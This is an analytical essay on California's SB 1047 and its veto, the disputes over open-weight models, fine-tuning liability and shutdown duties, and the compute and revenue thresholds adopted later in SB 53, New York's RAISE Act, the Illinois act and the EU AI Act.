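The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and many startups, objected that companies have little or no control over a model after somebody downloads it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported on the coalition's letter in June, and on Wiener's promise that open-source developers would not be liable for models that had been substantially fine-tuned. The June 20 amendment limited this protection to models fine-tuned with more than 3×10^25 operations, an amount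 of computing that hardly anybody could afford.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, went further on August 6 in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024). She wrote that if someone misused a model, the bill would hold the original developer liable too, although no developer can predict every use. This overstated the rule, because the bill did not make developers automatically liable for misuse. A developer that had met its duties would not have violated the bill. The bill also covered only critical harms.

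Ng objected to the duties themselves. He quoted a requirement for protections against "unsafe post-training modifications" of a covered model and "all covered model derivatives", and pointed out that researchers disagree about how to provide them. His quotation has an ellipsis after "derivatives" where both the June proposal and the enrolled bill have the words "controlled by the developer", so this duty did not extend to derivatives on other people's computers. He made a stronger point when he asked how a developer could know what a jury would consider reasonable several years later.

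The August amendments partly answered Ng's objections. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, and listed evidence that a court should consider, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol and how it compared with those of similar companies. They also removed the penalty of perjury, which Ng had criticized too. The sponsors argued that existing law already required developers to take reasonable care. That is a good answer to the charge that the standard was unheard of, but it gives developers no way to know in advance which releases would meet the standard.

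Supporters also pointed to the new requirement that the developer's model have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. Calvin gave the example of a malicious actor who turns a safe model into a dangerous one but could have built a dangerous one from scratch just as easily. In that case, the original developer would not be liable. According to the sponsors' summary, the question was often whether the harm would have happened anyway.

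This protection was weaker than it sounds for open-weight models. Hardly any criminal could train a $100 million model from scratch, so if one downloaded a covered model and fine-tuned it for a few thousand dollars, the released weights would usually have made a difference to what the criminal could do. The developer would have had a better defense if an equally capable model was already public or an ordinary person could have found the same information elsewhere. The first company to publish weights at a new level of capability would therefore have taken the greatest legal risk.

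That company would still have been liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care. But if its tests showed that a small amount of fine-tuning could make the model useful for building a biological weapon, it might have had no safeguard that would survive release, and the bill would then have required it to keep the weights private. Supporters could fairly say that this was the bill's purpose. Critics were right that the August amendments did not remove this constraint on open release, but the bill did not ban open-weight models. A company could still publish any model that posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm.

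### The shutdown requirement

Li also wrote that a "kill switch" in every model above the threshold would devastate open-source development, because people would hesitate to build on programs that someone else could delete. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and the ranking member of the House science committee, made the same argument the next day in a letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product around a system if its developer "could pull the plug at any time".

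Wiener replied to Lofgren on August 11 that developers needed to be able to shut down only models in their own possession, not those they had released openly (Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave Li much the same answer (Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*), and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) listed the scope of the shutdown requirement among the points opponents had misrepresented.

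Wiener was right, even before the August amendments, that the shutdown duty did not extend to downloaded copies outside the developer's control. The definition proposed in June referred to shutting down "a covered model" without adding that the developer must control it, which gave critics a slight basis in the text for disagreeing. But a downloaded copy was a derivative, and the duty applied only to derivatives that the developer controlled. The enrolled bill removed that basis by applying the same limit to covered models.

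The concern about shutdowns made more sense for startups that use a model on its developer's servers, as Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had argued. The August amendments removed the explicit references to shutdown and deletion as court remedies, but a judge could still have issued an injunction that took a model offline.

### Startups that build on other companies' models

Lofgren's main argument about startups concerned liability rather than the shutdown rule. She wrote that smaller companies have advanced models because bigger companies make them available, and that if the bill made those bigger companies liable for misuse, "the natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models". The bill could therefore hurt startups that had no duties under it. Engine (2024), a nonprofit that represents startups, likewise argued that open models spare young companies the most expensive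 part of development and let them concentrate on fine-tuning.

Wiener's reply did not address this. He wrote that the bill "does not apply to startups or smaller companies", since it covered only models above the $100 million floor and derivative models "overhauled at significant expense". His often-repeated line about $100 million had left out overhauled models. The bill, however, would have classed an overhauled model as a new covered model rather than a derivative, and it set no minimum expense for the overhaul until the amendments announced four days later. Lofgren was asking about startups that depend on someone else's release, and it made no difference to them that the law did not apply to them directly.

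Meta's decisions mattered most here because its Llama models were among the most popular open-weight models. Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, said the company was concerned about the bill's effect "particularly on open source innovation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). He spoke the week before the amendments and called the bill "really hard" to fix. Meta declined to comment on the amended bill.

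Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the same newspaper that the amendments appeared to be "more about optics than substance" and did little for academics and open-source developers. He had a point about access to future models, but he was too dismissive of the $10 million condition, which protected university laboratories and small companies from a later agency decision. Lofgren still opposed the bill after the amendments, writing that it would continue to apply "liability to downstream use", as quoted in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*.

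In June, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had raised almost the opposite concern, that lighter duties for derivatives would entrench the largest developers by encouraging companies to build on their models instead of training their own. Both effects were possible because the bill imposed lighter duties on companies that adapted a covered model but made it legally risky to publish one for others to adapt.

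People could only guess how many releases the bill would have prevented. Startups would have kept the open-weight models they were already using, because none of those met the thresholds. They could have lost access to later and larger models if Meta or another developer concluded that it could not release the weights with reasonable care, or did not want to defend the release in court.

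## The veto and the thresholds that later laws chose, September 2024 to December 2026

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the kind of threshold the bill used. He wrote that the key question was whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model, or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". His reasons had little to do with the summer's arguments, and he did not mention startups, fine-tuning or open-weight models.

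Wiener had added the cost floor to reassure startups, but Newsom thought that a law covering only "the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that the bill was too strict with large models, because it applied the same standards whether or not they were used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

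Wiener replied in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the governor had criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no basis in evidence, and said he would have welcomed the criticism while the Legislature could still make changes.

The two complaints are compatible, since a threshold can miss some dangerous models and include some harmless ones. Newsom was right that the bill would miss some dangerous models. The June amendment had made this worse by deleting the similar-performance branch, which could have covered models that cost less to train. Even that branch used general benchmarks, so it would probably have missed a model trained only on biological data, for example.

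But this is a reason to extend a law to more models, and the veto left the large ones uncovered too. Newsom's alternative of looking at how people use a system suits hiring or medical decisions better than weapons, because somebody building a weapon will not follow rules about deployment. Mowshowitz similarly argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that safety rules had to apply when a company develops a system, since nobody could enforce restrictions on users afterward.

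News reports of the veto often got the thresholds wrong. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* described covered models as costing at least $100 million "to use". Legal Dive wrote that the bill covered models that cost over $100 million to develop "or" used large computing resources, when a model had to meet both conditions. Wiener's defense, as reported in West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024), included the $10 million for fine-tuning that his usual line left out. His office's statement on the veto left it out again, describing the bill as covering only systems that cost over $100 million to train.

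### California's SB 53: operations and revenue

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, quotes the group's June 2025 report. The group concluded that training-compute thresholds, if used at all, might work best as "an initial filter" to find developers who deserve a closer look. It still preferred compute to monetary cost, which it called "difficult to calibrate across different developers". SB 1047 had partly addressed this difficulty by making every developer calculate costs from average cloud prices.

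Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the cost test. In early July 2025 it applied to anyone who had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. (The committee's analysts at one point described this as 10^26 operations per second, confusing a total with a speed.) The committee then added a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million, to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups". It cited a transparency framework that Anthropic had published that month. SB 1047 had used the same dollar figure for the cost of training one model.

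The $100 million figure had been in place for less than two months when amendments of September 5 raised it to $500 million. This was one of several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to a second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the bill became law on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) confirms that the enacted law kept both the 10^26-operation and $500 million thresholds.

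The law has two levels of duties. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about each model, report serious safety incidents and not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliated companies, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model.

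Revenue has practical advantages over training cost as a test. A company can read it from its accounts without estimating the average price of a GPU-hour, and cheaper chips do not exempt anyone. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A startup that raised $5 billion, spent $1 billion of it training a model and had nothing yet to sell would have had a developer's full duties under SB 1047, but would have only the lighter ones under SB 53. Andreessen Horowitz and Mowshowitz had argued about this kind of well-funded young company in 2024.

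Newsom's objection about smaller models applies almost as well to SB 53 as it did to SB 1047. Neither bill covers a dangerous model trained with 5×10^25 operations. His best defense for signing only SB 53 is that its requirements are much lighter. It requires disclosure and does not forbid a release, so it does less harm when it covers a safe model, but the lighter requirements do not address the dangerous models it misses.

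The July version would have let the Attorney General revise the definition of a large developer, but not extend it to less well-resourced firms. If those firms turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to propose a remedy to the Legislature. The September amendments removed this power. The California Department of Technology now recommends changes to the definitions in an annual report, the first due by January 1, 2027, but only the Legislature can act on it.

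### Fine-tuned models under SB 53

SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. Its threshold of 10^26 operations covers the original training and any later fine-tuning or material modification, according to Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained*. A developer that trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and then adds 2×10^25 of further training therefore has a frontier model. This rule settles how much earlier training to count, which SB 1047 left open.

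SB 53 probably does not cover people who fine-tune somebody else's model. Its definition of a frontier developer requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Suppose a startup adds 5×10^25 operations to an open-weight model that another company trained with 2×10^26. This would cost about $69 million by the earlier calculation for 2024, and under SB 1047 it would have made the startup the developer of a new covered model. Under SB 53 the startup seems to have no duties as a frontier developer, because it used only half the required computing power itself.

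The original company is not liable for the startup's version either. SB 53 "does not impose downstream liability", according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* makes the same point about harms caused by AI systems generally. This removed most of the 2024 dispute over open-weight models. It also means the law may not require anyone to assess the result if a heavy fine-tune makes a model dangerous.

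### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) began with SB 1047's numbers. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It defined that cost more precisely than SB 1047 had, pricing "the final training run" at average published cloud prices in the United States, which clearly excluded abandoned runs and private discounts.

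It also set a threshold for distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one or on its outputs to give it similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. This partly addressed Newsom's concern about small models, since distillation can make a cheap model nearly as capable as an expensive one.

The $5 million limit had a narrower reach because the act's duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A startup that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. In practice, the limit would mostly have covered smaller models that large companies distilled from their own larger models.

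Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She wrote that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), replaces the original definitions with California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It contains no compute-cost test and no rule for distilled models. Hochul signed the bill on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

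MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* correctly explains that the final version follows California's definition. But some descriptions of the new law still use the old limits. An article in the National Law Review gives the $500 million revenue test and then defines a frontier model as one with compute costs over $100 million, including distilled models, though it later reports that Hochul had the cost thresholds replaced.

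Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The thresholds are again 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, but large frontier developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), although SB 1047 would have. The revenue threshold therefore matters more in Illinois, because developers that cross it must pay for annual audits as well as complete more paperwork.

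Illinois also words its definition of a frontier developer slightly differently. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text that preceded the governor's signature, covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". It does not say that the person must have used all of that power. This could arguably include a startup that fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model, though the more natural reading is the same as in California.

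### The European Union's one-third rule

The European Union kept a threshold for people who modify other companies' models. Under its AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model has duties similar to those of a developer in SB 1047. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the main indication that a modifier has become a provider is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

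The European Commission's relative threshold resembles the 25 percent rule that California tried and dropped in June 2024, and it has the same weakness. If the original model took 10^27 operations to train, someone could add 3×10^26 without becoming a provider. The Commission argues that a fixed number would treat large and small models unequally, because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes proportionally more compute. This is a good argument if the threshold is meant to track effort, but it is less convincing if the threshold is meant to track danger, since a large addition to a very capable model may matter more than a small addition to a weak one.

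California's 25 percent rule had required developers to give fine-tuners the information they needed. The Commission instead uses a substitute threshold when a modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it. For the most capable models, which the act classes as posing "systemic risk", the substitute is about 3.3×10^24 operations. The startup that added 5×10^25 operations to a 2×10^26 model would be at 25 percent, below the one-third threshold. But if the original company had kept its compute secret and nobody could estimate it, the startup would be far above the substitute threshold.

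A modifier that becomes a provider usually has duties only for its modification. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full duties for such models, because the Commission thinks the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the change in risk. Publishing the weights does not exempt a provider from these duties. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold in 2025. Its power to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness.

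The EU also comes closest to what Newsom asked for, because it uses compute as a first test that officials can correct in both directions. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the provider can try to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A developer of a small model therefore cannot tell from training compute alone that it will stay outside the stricter rules.

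| Law | Models covered | Who has the main duties | When someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | The model's developer | At 3×10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million, or distilled for over $5 million | Developers that spent over $100 million in total | No separate threshold |
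| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois act | Over 10^26 operations, including later training | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Probably only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations |
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Over 10^25 operations, presumed to pose systemic risk | The model's provider | Above one third of the original compute |

### The 2024 limits at 2026 prices

If SB 1047 had become law, the price of computing would have determined whether the operation count or the cost floor mattered more in late 2026. That price can only be estimated, because the cost of a GPU-hour varies with the chip, the provider and the length of the contract. The research group Epoch AI found in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that the compute in the largest training runs was growing about 4.6-fold a year while investment in them grew about threefold. Better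 hardware and longer training runs would account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. If all of that came from cheaper computing, the cost of 10^26 operations would have fallen from $139 million in mid-2024 (on an H100 at $2 an hour) to about $48 million by December 2026.

Training with 10^26 operations probably cost between $48 million and $139 million in late 2026. This range is rough because Epoch measured the price of buying chips, and rental prices can move differently when chips are scarce. At the lower end, $100 million would buy 2.1×10^26 operations, so a model trained with between 10^26 and 2.1×10^26 operations would be exempt. The inflation adjustment would raise the floor slightly. A fine-tune of 3×10^25 operations would cost between $14 million and $42 million, so the $10 million condition would still exempt nobody.

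These differences hardly matter for the largest companies. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, or roughly $100 million a day. Much of that may have gone to serving customers rather than training, but a company with that budget could easily pass the $100 million floor with a single model.

The number of models above 10^26 operations is also uncertain. The first that Epoch identified was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, less than five months after the veto. In May 2025, Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* put the current number at "only a handful" and repeated the projection of 30.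 The two figures are hard to reconcile unless releases sped up greatly in the second half of 2026. Some developers do not disclose their training compute, and Epoch counts only notable, publicly known models, treating a model and its fine-tuned versions as one.

It is harder still to tell whether the leading open-weight models would have passed $100 million. In October 2026 Epoch ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. Z.ai does not appear to have disclosed the model's training cost. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter (a weight the model uses for a given token) per token of training data. By that rule, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 560 billion active parameters to reach 10^26 operations. Many open-weight models keep the number of active parameters much lower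 to save compute, so even a very large model could fall below 10^26.

Epoch found that GLM-5.3 performed about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If Z.ai trained it for less than $100 million, SB 1047 would have exempted it while probably covering closed models with roughly the same abilities. That would support both Newsom's objection and Mowshowitz's earlier complaint about the floor. But if the training also took fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would not cover the model either.
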